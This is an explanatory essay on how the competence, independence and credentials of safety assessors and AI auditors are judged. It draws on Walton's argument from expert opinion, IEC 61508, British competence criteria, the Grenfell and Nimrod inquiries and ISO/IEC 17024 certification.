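# Competence and Credentials of Safety Assessors and AI Auditors

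## What makes an assessor competent, and why does a safety argument depend on it?

Safety assessors judge whether a system, an organisation or an argument about safety is acceptable. They work in aviation, rail, nuclear power, medicine, construction and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some are auditors, who check an organisation or a system against stated criteria, while others must form their own view of how much danger remains. Regulators, buyers and members of the public, known as relying parties, act on these judgments, mostly without being able to check them. Examinations, licences, registers and inspection regimes exist to persuade relying parties that an assessor is competent, meaning able to apply knowledge and skill to get the intended result in a given job. A credential is any outward sign that an assessor offers as proof of competence.

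An assessor's judgment often ends up as one step in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Suppose that the safety case for a new AI model contains this line:

> An independent assessor judged the remaining risk acceptable.

An official who did not run the tests and could not interpret the results alone has to decide whether the model may go on the market. What entitles the official to believe the line?

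### Expert opinion as a form of argument

The philosopher Douglas Walton tried to work out when an appeal to expert opinion is reasonable, though logic textbooks had long treated it as a fallacy. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, set out the argument as two premises and a conclusion: source E is an expert in subject domain S, which includes proposition A; E asserts that A is true; therefore A is true. In the imagined safety case, E is the assessor and A is the proposition that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the line gives no indication of S, the assessor's domain of expertise.

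The argument is defeasible, which means that it gives reasonable grounds for its conclusion until new information undermines them. Walton's scheme comes with six critical questions, which an argument of this kind must survive before anyone accepts its conclusion:

1. **Expertise.** How credible is E as an expert? The sub-questions cover E's name and employer, degrees and licences, standing among peers, practical record and publications.
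2. **Field.** Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. **Opinion.** What did E actually assert, and does it imply A?
4. **Trustworthiness.** Is E honest, conscientious and free of bias?
5. **Consistency.** Do other experts agree with A?
6. **Backup evidence.** What evidence does E's assertion rest on?

*On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock that shows how an unanswered question affects the argument. An object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Then the observer learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, a reader who discovers that the assessor knew nothing about AI loses this reason for thinking the model is safe, but does not learn that the model is dangerous.

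Godden and Walton put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the expert. A critic may raise any of the questions without evidence, and the argument fails until the question is answered. Walton also describes Carneades, a computer model of argument that assigns the burden separately for each question, because some questions defeat the argument just by being asked and others need supporting evidence. This approach suits a safety case rather well. The developer chose the assessor and has the CV, so the developer should show that the assessor is competent. A critic who alleges dishonesty can fairly be expected to offer some evidence.

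More radically, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that expert opinion is weak support even when both premises are true, since studies find experts only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to "E says A, therefore A" and left out the questions meant to filter out weak appeals to experts. This reply works against a blanket dismissal of experts, but it helps less in a field where nobody's judgment is much good, because even the best-qualified person may still be a poor guide. One of the sub-questions under "field" addresses this problem directly: is this a genuine area of knowledge? Whether the judgment of risk is such an area is partly an empirical question, and there is research on it.

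Walton's lists of questions are still used for checking. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the commitments of AI agents auditable, uses them as a test battery and scores the share of applicable questions that have been answered. This score measures completeness, so even a full score can include bad answers.

### How good an expert, and in what?

Expertise is a matter of degree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an authority as someone who knows more propositions about a subject, or knows them better, than almost anybody else. Walton objects that this definition rests on a numerical comparison and would make the lesser of two experts no expert at all. Counting propositions is also a poor test of assessors, because what matters is whether they find the defect, and they can know a great many propositions and still miss it.

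The field question probably causes more trouble, though it looks easier. Walton's original 1989 version had a separate premise that "A is within the domain", but the later version folds it into the premise about expertise, where a hurried reader can miss it. The claim "the remaining risk is acceptable" depends on knowledge of how the system works, how it can fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm would follow. It also depends on a judgment about what the people exposed to that harm should have to accept, and an engineer has no special standing to make that judgment. Godden and Walton's sub-questions include whether expert knowledge is directly relevant to the issue, how close a neighbouring field is, and whether an expert in a fast-moving field has kept up. An expert in banking software security might easily pass the expertise question and fail every one of these for an AI model.

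At Grenfell Tower, a residential block in London where a fire killed 72 people on 14 June 2017, nobody established whether the fire risk assessor had the necessary expertise or whether it was in the right field. Carl Stokes, who worked alone, had assessed the building for its manager, the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO). On a sample assessment that he sent to the TMO in 2010, he put a long string of letters after his name. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell fire risk assessor misled KCTMO over qualifications, inquiry hears*, Stokes accepted that he had either invented them or based them on training courses, though he refused to agree that he had significantly misled anyone. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 36* reports that he also admitted he had never produced a fire risk assessment for a high-rise residential block before he started working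 on them.

### Why relying parties turn to institutions

Telling good expert judgment from bad takes much of an expert's knowledge. Courts have struggled with this for centuries. Godden and Walton describe how judges and juries may have all the evidence and still not know how much weight to give it. They are tempted to defer to the expert, who then in effect decides the case. Calling a second expert does not help much if the two disagree, because the jury lacks the knowledge to decide between them.

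American courts first treated success in the marketplace as proof of expertise. Critics pointed out that this test was "incapable of distinguishing astrophysics from astrology", that some real fields have no market, and that it confused the quality of the expert with the quality of the expertise. In 1923 a federal appeals court considering an early lie detector asked instead whether the method had gained general acceptance in its field. A layperson can easily apply that test, but it may exclude a sound method that is too new to be accepted and admit an old one that was accepted without anyone examining it closely.

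An official reading a safety case has only a document and cannot cross-examine the expert behind it, as the other side can in court. Walton adds that a halo surrounds expert pronouncements, so a layperson who asks an awkward question can be made to look presumptuous.

Godden and Walton's sub-questions under "expertise" show how laypeople usually assess an expert whose competence they cannot judge directly. The sub-questions cover employer, degrees, licences, years of experience and publications, all of which a layperson can look up. The layperson checks whether the person holds a certificate because only another expert could judge whether the person is any good. That check is only as reliable as the work of whoever issued the certificate.

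### The chain of reliance

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as showing that a product, process, system, person or body meets specified requirements. The assessment is first-party when the provider does it, second-party when someone with a user's interest does it, such as a purchaser, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who works on behalf of the provider and under its control still counts as first-party. The word "independent" in the imagined safety case therefore needs checking too, because developers could easily use it for such a consultant.

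Certification is a third party's formal statement that requirements have been met. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal statement that a certifier, inspector or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. In these terms, a person holds certification from a certifier that holds accreditation. An "accredited auditor" is usually either certified or employed by an accredited firm. The difference matters because the firm's employee may never have been examined individually.

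Relying on an assessor also means relying on the bodies that check assessors. A certifier assesses the person under rules that have their own standard, an accreditation body assesses the certifier, and other accreditation bodies review that accreditation body. In 2026, for instance, Ireland's national accreditation body, INAB, hosted a review team led by Philippe Cassan of COFRAC, its French counterpart, according to INAB's *Peer Evaluation 2026* (2026). EU law provides for these reviews. Worldwide, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the recognition arrangements from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026. The peer reviews follow the standard ISO/IEC 17011, and regional groups of accreditors continue to support them, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch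 unifies international accreditation organisations*.

The chain can break at the bottom, as with Stokes's letters, when a client accepts a credential without checking it and no certifier backs it.

Certifiers themselves can fail. The public Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products. Although the BBA certified products rather than people, it was in the same position as any certifier that depends on fees from those it certifies. In 2008 it issued a certificate stating a fire classification for Kingspan's K15 insulation without obtaining any test data on the product. Until December 2013 it effectively let Kingspan dictate the passages on fire performance. The inquiry found that for some years nobody at the BBA had any real expertise in how materials perform in fire, or understood the need for it. It traced the problem to the conflict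 between attracting customers and investigating them rigorously.

An accreditor may find a problem and still not get it fixed. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assessed the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran large-scale fire tests on cladding. The Independent reported evidence to the Grenfell Tower inquiry that UKAS had repeatedly identified problems in BRE's work since 2005. UKAS's accreditation director, when asked about a 2021 report on BRE, agreed that the firm appeared not to have learned from the past. UKAS has since said that it changed its assessment processes in response to the fire.

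No higher body oversees the accreditors, so they review one another. The argument for this arrangement is that they know the work, but each also has an interest in the reputation of the whole system. Membership is also incomplete. Germany's accreditor attended the new global body's meetings in April 2026 only as an observer, and the decision on joining was still open. DAkkS (2026) noted that recognition across borders takes effect only where a law or contract refers to the arrangement. Coverage also varies by activity. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* shows that the regional group for the Americas added certification of persons to its scope only in November 2024, while the Arab group's application was still in progress.

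For this reason, Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) recommends that regulators use wording that ends with "for the relevant standard and scope". A certifier's accreditation for one scheme does not support its certificates under another. Reviewers higher up the chain are also further from the original judgment. The team that reviewed Ireland's accreditation body looked at how such a body works, and nobody at that level reads the assessor's report on the AI model.

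### What competence is not

ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. Competence is a third property, and Stokes's work shows that an assessor can fail on one of these without failing on the others. After a fire in October 2015 at Adair Tower, another block under the TMO, he gave high priority to fitting self-closing devices on flat doors. Managers who knew far less about fire safety wanted the rating lowered, and he changed it to "strong advice". His technical judgment had been sound, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that he gave way under pressure. At Grenfell Tower itself, the fault was in his competence, and more independence would not have helped him find the defects. Four assessments between 2012 and 2016 identified defects in four flat doors, only one of them on the inside. After the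 fire, about 77 of 120 self-closing devices were missing or broken, and the inquiry thought it unlikely that Stokes had routinely looked at the inside of doors.

The inquiry's two expert witnesses said that giving way at Adair Tower fell below the standard of a reasonably competent assessor. They treated the nerve to resist a client as part of competence, which seems right for a job that consists of delivering unwelcome findings.

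Authority and reputation are poorer substitutes for competence. An official can have the authority to decide without any technical knowledge. BRE had an international reputation in fire safety and, for many years, the only facility in the country able to run the large-scale cladding test, but the inquiry found that inadequate practices and a lack of scientific rigour marred much of its work.

Competence can belong to a person, a team or a firm. A large assessment needs a team, and a team with every required skill can still make mistakes when combining its members' work. Godden and Walton's sub-question for this case is whether anyone checked that premises from different experts agree. A firm's competence also includes choosing who does the work, training them and reviewing the result. Local Authority Building Control, another certifier in the Grenfell case, gave first assessments of insulation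 products to building control officers who lacked the necessary knowledge, and its peer reviewers did not take their task seriously enough to notice. BRE had never trained its test hall manager in what independence required, and he advised manufacturers whose products he was testing. A credential held by either the firm or the person it sends is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### What a certificate can settle

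The official with the safety case cannot begin to answer the expertise question, because the line does not name the assessor. Walton lists failing to name the expert among the most common faults in everyday appeals to expertise. If the assessor is named, a certificate is evidence that they met a set standard on a certain date, and the official can ask the certifier whether it has since suspended or withdrawn the certificate. The certificate helps answer the field question only if its scope covers judging the risks of this kind of AI model, so a certificate in auditing a company's management procedures would not help.

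A certificate gives a little support for the assessor's trustworthiness if the certifier enforces a code of conduct, but no certifier was present when the developer discussed the draft findings with the assessor. No certificate can answer the other three questions. The official needs the assessor's own report to learn what the assessor asserted and with what qualifications, since "acceptable" may be the developer's summary of four pages of conditions. To learn whether other experts agree, the official needs a second assessor who has not seen the first one's answer. Someone competent also has to look at the tests to find out what the opinion is based on.

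## How do safety-critical industries decide who may assess a system?

Chemical plants, railways, nuclear sites and aircraft makers have relied for decades on computers to prevent accidents, so their regulators and customers have often had to decide whose approval of such a system to accept. Most of them first write down what the assessment involves, then look for someone whose record matches it.

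### What IEC 61508 requires

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system acting correctly when danger appears, for example when a gas detector closes a valve. The general standard for it is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Several industries have based their own standards on it.

IEC 61508 requires both audits and assessments. A functional safety audit checks whether people follow safety procedures. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges from evidence whether the system will reduce risk as much as intended, then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, notes that an assessment depends more on the assessor's technical competence than an audit does.

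Assessors have little time to use that competence. According to *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), one or two people typically prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on the visit and interviews. They spot-check the main documents rather than reading everything. One item on a typical checklist is whether the designers have kept a single fault from disabling several redundant channels at once. Anyone can tick that item after reading a design document, but an assessor needs some experience of such failures to think of asking whether the channels share a power supply.

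According to Process Engineering's *Briefing*, the first edition of the standard required competence only of the people doing these assessments, and the 2010 edition extended the requirement to everyone with a defined safety task. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* explain that a person who installs a pressure transmitter need not be a functional safety expert but must be competent to install it. Employers must also keep competence up to date and continue to assess it. They must consider factors such as the person's responsibilities, the supervision available, the consequences of failure, the novelty of the design and the relevance of previous experience. But the standard contains no examination, pass mark or list of accepted qualifications. Generowicz (2013) points out in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* that it does not specify how to define or measure competence.

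### How independent must the assessor be?

IEC 61508 is much more precise about independence. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) gives definitions based on the standard. An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments directly responsible for those activities. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources.

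Two tables in the 2010 edition set the minimum. One goes by the severity of the consequences and covers the work before and after the electronic system is built, such as hazard analysis and operation. The other covers the design and building of the system and its software, and goes by the safety integrity level (SIL), which is a target for reliability. A SIL 1 function that is seldom called upon must fail on fewer than one demand in ten, and a SIL 4 function on fewer than one in 10,000. The two tables rise in the same four steps:

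| Step | Consequence of failure | Integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | SIL 1 | Independent person |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Independent person; department in harder cases |
| 3 | Several deaths | SIL 3 | Independent department; organisation in harder cases |
| 4 | Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

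A case is harder when the developers have little experience with similar designs, the design is unusually complex, or the technology is new.

A company can use its own people as an "independent organisation" if they are skilled in the work and have separate management and resources, according to a note from the standard reproduced by Omron, an automation company. A small company may have to go outside even for an independent person. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) puts more stress on separation from the development organisation at higher levels, though Intertek sells independent assessments and has an interest in the stricter reading. Intertek says it often sees companies carry an arrangement that was acceptable at SIL 2 over to SIL 3, then discover late in the project that the assessor is too close to the design team.

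According to Intertek, the tables are meant to protect against self-confirmation bias, the tendency of people to find that their own work is sound. But independence also makes the competence requirement harder to meet, which the tables don't account for. A colleague of the developer already knows the system and its history, while an assessor from another organisation has to learn both from documents that the developer selects. This problem is greatest for systems whose failure would kill the most people, because they require the most independent assessors.

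The third edition of IEC 61508 had not been published by early December 2026. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November, and a standards catalogue still lists IEC (2026) as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition will add more detailed requirements on competence and a mandatory annex on independence. In the draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), this annex has separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

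### The British competence criteria

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the British Computer Society (BCS) and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published *Competence Criteria for Safety-related System Practitioners* in 1999 and revised it lightly in 2007. Employers could use these criteria when they needed something more definite than "competent". HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), issued with the IET and BCS, describes how to run a competence management system that uses such criteria.

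The first step is to find the job. The criteria divide the work into 12 functions:

- corporate functional safety management
- project safety assurance management
- hazard and risk analysis
- safety requirements specification
- architectural design
- hardware
- software
- human factors
- safety validation
- maintenance and modification
- procurement
- independent safety assessment

Assessment is a separate job from design, so someone who has designed safety systems well for 20 years still has to show that they can assess them.

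Each function breaks down into tasks and attributes. The software function has seven tasks, such as coding and analysing the code, and four attributes, including team working and openness. The tasks and attributes for independent safety assessment include planning, auditing, reviewing documents, assessing other people's safety analysis, eliciting information, forming a judgment and personal integrity. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), written by a group from four British professional bodies, builds on this list by adding knowledge of the industry, the technology, the law and the relevant standards.

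The employer then decides which of three levels the job needs. A supervised practitioner knows enough good practice to do the work without placing an excessive burden on whoever checks it. A practitioner can work without detailed supervision and has experience to prove it. An expert understands why people do things in certain ways, knows how earlier systems failed and can cope with a novel situation. The 61508 Association expects whoever has overall accountability for an assessment to be an expert, because that person has to think beyond the rules.

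Every element has a criterion for each level. Generowicz quotes the criteria for defining the scope of a project. A supervised practitioner "can identify the main categories of information required" and describe how people obtain it. A practitioner must use design documents, working notes or minutes to illustrate how this was done on real projects. The expert's criterion for this element is the same as the practitioner's, so other criteria must distinguish the two levels.

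The ISA Working Group lists several kinds of evidence that candidates can use to show competence: projects described in a CV, training records, assessed courses, peer-reviewed papers, and work on standards or safety committees. Generowicz adds that the evidence must be relevant to the technology in question, cover all the criteria, be recent, and be verifiably the candidate's own work. The last requirement matters because engineers work in teams, and a CV that lists a successful project may not show who found the faults.

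HSE tells employers not to accept certificates in place of their own assessment, although a certificate can reduce the work involved. Employers should ask whether the test covered behaviour in real situations and whether it came straight after the training, in which case it may have measured short-term memory. Generowicz compared the main training certificates in functional safety and concluded that none measures competence. An examination can test whether someone can calculate a probability of failure, but it is a poor test of whether they can inspect software or judge how far to trust a failure rate.

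Finally, the employer compares the results with the job and records any restrictions, such as a need for supervision, along with the assessor's name and an expiry date for the assessment. HSE sets no standard interval between assessments, but the employer must reassess the person before the expiry date and should check whether the old result still holds if the person's duties change. HSE's reason is that competent people can become unaware of their limits again, either because technology changes or because routine work leads to bad habits. Between assessments, managers should watch for repeated mistakes and learn from incidents.

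Generowicz reports that the competence criteria work well at his engineering firm, which has used them since 2004. Staff claim elements of competence, an experienced assessor checks the evidence, and people who still need supervision may not sign documents as approved. But this is one satisfied user's experience, and he gives no count of errors before and after the firm adopted the criteria. The criteria have also proved hard to use. The IET followed them with its *Code of Practice* (2016), which runs to 138 pages. According to The 61508 Association, users generally found the code daunting, and the IET published a simpler framework in 2022.

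A buyer who hires an outside assessor follows a shorter process. The ISA Working Group advises the buyer to describe the system's novelty, complexity and technology, derive the competences needed, and check the assessor's claims against CVs, training records or an interview. The buyer needs some competence to do this, or a safety adviser who has it, so it still takes an expert to recognise one. The working group also notes that buyers do not usually specify behavioural competences, which include resisting inappropriate influence and noticing when one's independence is weakening. The Grenfell assessor gave way to a client at Adair Tower, and a buyer who followed the usual practice would not have asked about the ability to resist such pressure.

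### A worked example: John Smith

HSE's guidance contains the record of a fictional engineer, John Smith, whom an employer is considering for work on shutdown software. The shutdown systems protect chemical plants on land and at sea, run on duplicated or triplicated controllers, have up to 1,000 inputs and outputs, and must reach SIL 2 or SIL 3. Smith's evidence is a design specification for software that controls a sequence of operations in a car plant.

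HSE considers Smith as a designer. Suppose instead that an offshore operator proposes him as the assessor of a SIL 3 emergency shutdown system:

| What the task needs | What Smith can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turning safety requirements into software design | A car-plant specification that follows his employer's procedures | Met, for sequence control |
| Recognising design constraints | Checks for safe conditions in every state, and single entry and exit points for each sequence | Met, for sequence control |
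| Knowledge of shutdown systems | No specific expertise | Gap |
| Judging other people's safety analysis | Nothing | Gap |
| Independence at SIL 3 | Depends on his employer and reporting line | Check separately |

Smith is an experienced software designer, but his CV is a weaker match than a client might easily assume, because car plant controllers and shutdown systems fail differently. When the controller in a car plant goes wrong, the line usually stops or misbehaves and somebody notices. A shutdown system may wait for months without having to act, so a fault can stay hidden until gas escapes. Smith would probably check the logic of the shutdown sequence competently, but he might never ask how the operator would discover a valve that had been stuck for months.

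The 61508 Association warns of this kind of omission. The most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed, and people who work beyond their experience often do not realize what they do not know. Interviewing Smith about his own work would not expose the gap, because everything he said would be correct.

HSE allows precautions such as closer supervision for minor shortfalls. Smith's gaps are too large for him to lead the assessment, but he could join a team under someone who has assessed shutdown systems before. His record should then state the restriction and the experience he needs before it can be lifted.

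### Rail, nuclear power, health care and automated driving

The British criteria are voluntary, and other sectors have turned the same question into law or into a condition of approval.

The European Union's common safety method for railways, set out in Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013, requires a railway company or manufacturer that plans a significant change to appoint an independent assessment body. That body examines how the company managed the risks and whether the results are sound. A national accreditation body, or a recognition body named by the state, checks that the assessment body meets the international standard for inspection bodies and is competent in risk management, the parts of the railway that the change affects, and safety or quality management systems. The accreditation or recognition body approves it only for particular areas of the railway. The national safety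 authority may also act as the assessor. In either case, the company that proposed the change remains responsible for it and may reject the assessor's conclusions if it justifies its disagreement in writing.

On British nuclear sites, the operator decides who is competent, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation checks how it decides. Licence Condition 12 requires the operator to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" carry out duties that may affect safety, including writing and reviewing safety cases. The operator defines each role, assesses the people in it and keeps the records. Inspectors examine these arrangements and sample how they work, but do not examine every engineer. For people who control and supervise operations, the regulator can also tell the operator that an individual is unfit, and the operator must then remove that person from the role. This approach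 leaves the decision to people who know the work and can observe it for years, but who are also responsible for running the plant and filling posts.

**Health care.** In the English health service, the standards DCB0129, for makers of health software, and DCB0160, for organisations that deploy it, each require a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician with a current professional registration and knowledge of risk management in clinical work. The officer's employer makes the appointment and decides whether the person is competent. Professional registration confirms that the officer may practise as, say, a nurse or doctor, but it does not require any skill in assessing software. The officer is also not independent in the sense of IEC 61508, since a manufacturer's officer approves the safety case for the manufacturer's own product. The hospital's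 officer then reviews the product again, though often with less access to the design.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's continuous control, is unusually specific about who may audit the manufacturer's safety work. Auditors must be competent in ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system misreads the road. They must also be able to connect this work to cybersecurity. They demonstrate their competence through qualifications or equivalent training records, and the national approval authority, which may use a designated technical service for the work, must be satisfied with them. The UN has since worked on a general regulation for automated driving systems, built around a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety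 management. This leaves more to the auditor's judgment, so training records alone would be rather weak grounds for trusting that judgment.

Among the rail, nuclear, health and automated driving sectors, only rail routinely has an outside body examine the assessor's organisation against published competence requirements. In the nuclear and health sectors, an employer first judges whether the assessor is competent, and that employer often wants the project to go ahead. The UN's automated driving rule comes closest to accepting a credential as sufficient, perhaps because hardly anybody had assessed such cars when it was adopted in 2020.

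### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Much of it concerns the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The review concluded that this work was the best opportunity to prevent the accident and should have exposed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft.

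When BAE Systems presented the work as complete in 2004, it did not make clear to the ministry's Nimrod team that it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had grown out of the government's research laboratories, had the job of giving the team an independent view of BAE Systems' work. Nobody defined the exact scope of that job, and Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for never clarifying it.

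QinetiQ's staff went to the meetings at which the ministry considered the safety case, but raised no searching questions at the key ones. They did not read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check whether the company had classified the risks properly or had evidence for the measures meant to control them. QinetiQ nevertheless supported the sign-off. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

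This was mainly a failure of diligence. Any competent engineer who opened the reports could have seen how many hazards were unresolved, but QinetiQ did not open them. QinetiQ also failed to act independently. It was a separate organisation from BAE Systems and would have met the strictest requirement for separation in the IEC 61508 tables, but it went along with the manufacturer and the customer when it should have challenged them. There is less reason to blame a lack of technical competence, since QinetiQ had plenty of experience with military aircraft.

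The ISA Working Group counts forming a judgment and resisting influence among an assessor's competences, and by that standard QinetiQ's people fell short. They would probably still have passed a check of their degrees, employer and years in aviation. The ministry would have learned more by asking which documents they had read and which hazards they had traced through to the evidence. The working group published the first formal issue of its framework in October 2009, the same month as the review. The group expects assessors to plan the scope of their work and to justify their competence for it in writing. Such a plan would at least have made QinetiQ and its customer decide what the adviser was there to do.

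### Experience on similar systems

These industries differ over who should check an assessor, but they largely agree on what to look for. A person is competent to assess only particular kinds of system, such as railway signalling or shutdown software, and only up to a certain level of responsibility. The best available evidence of this competence is that they have worked on something similar. Automated driving is a partial exception, because the rule there accepts training records.

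Competence with one system may not carry over to a similar one. HSE gives the example of an engineer who develops software for engine management. HSE would not consider this engineer fully competent to write software for a computer-controlled suspension until they learn how the suspension fails, even though both systems may be in the same car. Wiring from a diagram, by contrast, is much the same everywhere, so a certificate can cover it quite well. Assessment is closer to the suspension example, because it depends on knowing how things go wrong.

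Long experience with a system can also mislead people. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. That record was real evidence about the aircraft's past, but it made people less curious about faults that had not yet caused an accident.

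Nobody has much experience with a new technology, so the rules for assessing it are stricter in other ways. IEC 61508 calls for more independence between the assessor and the developer when a design is novel, and the ISA Working Group wants buyers to specify and check competence more rigorously. Both precautions are sensible, but they don't give assessors experience with the technology.

Artificial intelligence already puts functional safety assessors in this position. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. The specification of a trained system is only implicit in its data, reviewers cannot check its code in the usual way, and its behaviour is harder to predict. The third edition will mention AI in its scope but will mostly refer readers to guidance elsewhere. An assessor with an excellent record over a whole career on IEC 61508 systems may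 therefore never have assessed one that learned its behaviour from data.

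## How does certification of persons work, and what does a certificate show?

An employer who follows HSE's guidance judges one engineer for one job and can watch the results, but a regulator or buyer who meets the engineer once cannot, and may look for a certificate instead. The international standard for certification of persons is ISO/IEC 17024, which first appeared in 2003 and reached its third edition in March 2026. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopted that edition without changes as *EN ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026).

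The standard sets rules for certifiers and contains no syllabus. Certifiers apply the rules to a certification scheme, which consists of the competence criteria for one occupation and the procedure for assessing people against them. A certifier can write its own scheme or run one that belongs to a government or another organisation. Suppose a certifier wants to certify people who assess emergency shutdown systems on offshore platforms, the job that the fictional John Smith was not yet ready to do.

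### From the job to the examination

The certifier first has to determine what the job involves. ISO (2025), a draft of the third edition that the International Organization for Standardization reworded in places before publication, requires a job analysis that identifies the tasks needed to do the work successfully and the competence each task requires. For the shutdown scheme, experienced assessors might list planning the visit, tracing each hazard to the function that controls it, and asking how the operator would discover a stuck valve. The prerequisites, the examination content and the interval before recertification must all be based on this analysis, so a task the experts forget will probably be missing from the rest of the scheme.

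Subject-matter experts must take part, and the certifier must fairly represent the parties with a significant interest without letting any one dominate. For instance, platform operators who pay for assessments might prefer a short list of tasks, while a training company might favour the topics it already teaches.

The scheme then sets the required competence and any prerequisites. The standard distinguishes competence from qualification, which is demonstrated education, training or work experience. A degree, for example, is a qualification that can be a prerequisite, but the certifier must show that it matches the competence the job needs. The certifier cannot require membership of an association. The draft makes a code of conduct optional. This is a weakness for assessors, who have to resist pressure from clients, but the standard also has to cover other occupations, such as welding.

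An examination may be written, oral, practical or observational. The certifier in the example could set multiple-choice questions on IEC 61508, or it could plant faults in the documents for a shutdown system and see which ones candidates find. The second examination is much closer to the job, but it is expensive to write, and examiners may disagree about a candidate who half-noticed a fault. ISO requires examinations to be reliable, meaning that scores should be consistent across dates, places, versions and examiners. Multiple-choice questions make this easy, so a certifier has some incentive to test what it can mark consistently.

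Examiners must be competent in the field, and the certifier must monitor their judgments, for example by observing the examiners or reviewing their reports. The certifier must also confirm each candidate's identity, keep out unauthorised aids and check the results for signs of cheating. Someone must supervise the examination in real time unless the certifier can show that other measures protect it equally well.

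### Setting the pass mark

The draft requires valid pass/fail decisions but does not name a method for setting the pass mark. Many certifiers use the Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971.

The certifier assembles a panel of judges who know the job and asks them to imagine a candidate who is only just competent. For each item in the examination, the judges estimate the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The certifier averages the judges' estimates for each item and adds up the averages. Suppose that the averages for five items are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5:

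> 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.5 correct answers out of 5, or 70%

The pass mark is therefore 70%. If next year's items are harder, the judges should give lower estimates and the mark should fall, so that the standard of competence stays the same.

The pass mark is the barely competent candidate's expected score, so such a candidate will fall below it about half the time. The certifier also has to round a pass mark of 3.5 out of 5, because candidates can only score whole numbers. If answers are independent, the barely competent candidate has a 52% chance of passing when the mark is rounded up to four and an 85% chance when it is rounded down to three. Rounding matters much less in an examination with 100 items, but luck still decides many results near the pass mark.

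The result also depends heavily on how able the judges imagine the candidate to be. If their estimates had been 0.1 higher on every item, the pass mark would have been 80%. Panels often revise their estimates after seeing how earlier candidates did on each item, which helps when judges underestimate how hard a question is. It helps less when they disagree about what competent work looks like. The method still produces an equally precise number, so a candidate who sees only "70%" cannot tell whether the judges agreed.

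### Decision, renewal and appeal

The certifier must review all the evidence, including the prerequisites, before deciding whether to certify a candidate, so passing the examination is not enough. The certifier cannot delegate this decision, and under the draft, the people who make it must not have trained or examined the candidate.

The rule for examiners is looser. According to CEN, the published text lets a trainer examine a candidate they have taught if the certifier can show how it controls the conflict of interest. The standard treats selling training, directly or through a related company, as a threat to a certifier's impartiality. A certifier that does so may not suggest that its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, and it may not require that course if an equivalent exists elsewhere.

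A certificate must give the holder's name, a unique identifier, the certifier, the scheme, the scope, and its effective and expiry dates. The scope is the specific job or role that the holder can perform competently. The certificate need not give the holder's score or number of attempts. The certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is current and what it covers.

A scheme may require surveillance, which is periodic monitoring of the holder's performance while the certificate is valid. In the shutdown scheme, an examiner might read one of the holder's assessment reports each year. The draft makes surveillance optional, so the certifier may learn nothing about the holder's work between the first examination and renewal.

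To recertify someone, the certifier has to confirm that they are still competent, and the holder's own declaration is not enough. The draft lists evidence to consider, including on-site assessment, professional development, structured interviews, records of satisfactory work and another examination. In choosing the recertification interval, the certifier must consider factors including changes in technology, the maturity of the field and the risks that an incompetent person would create.

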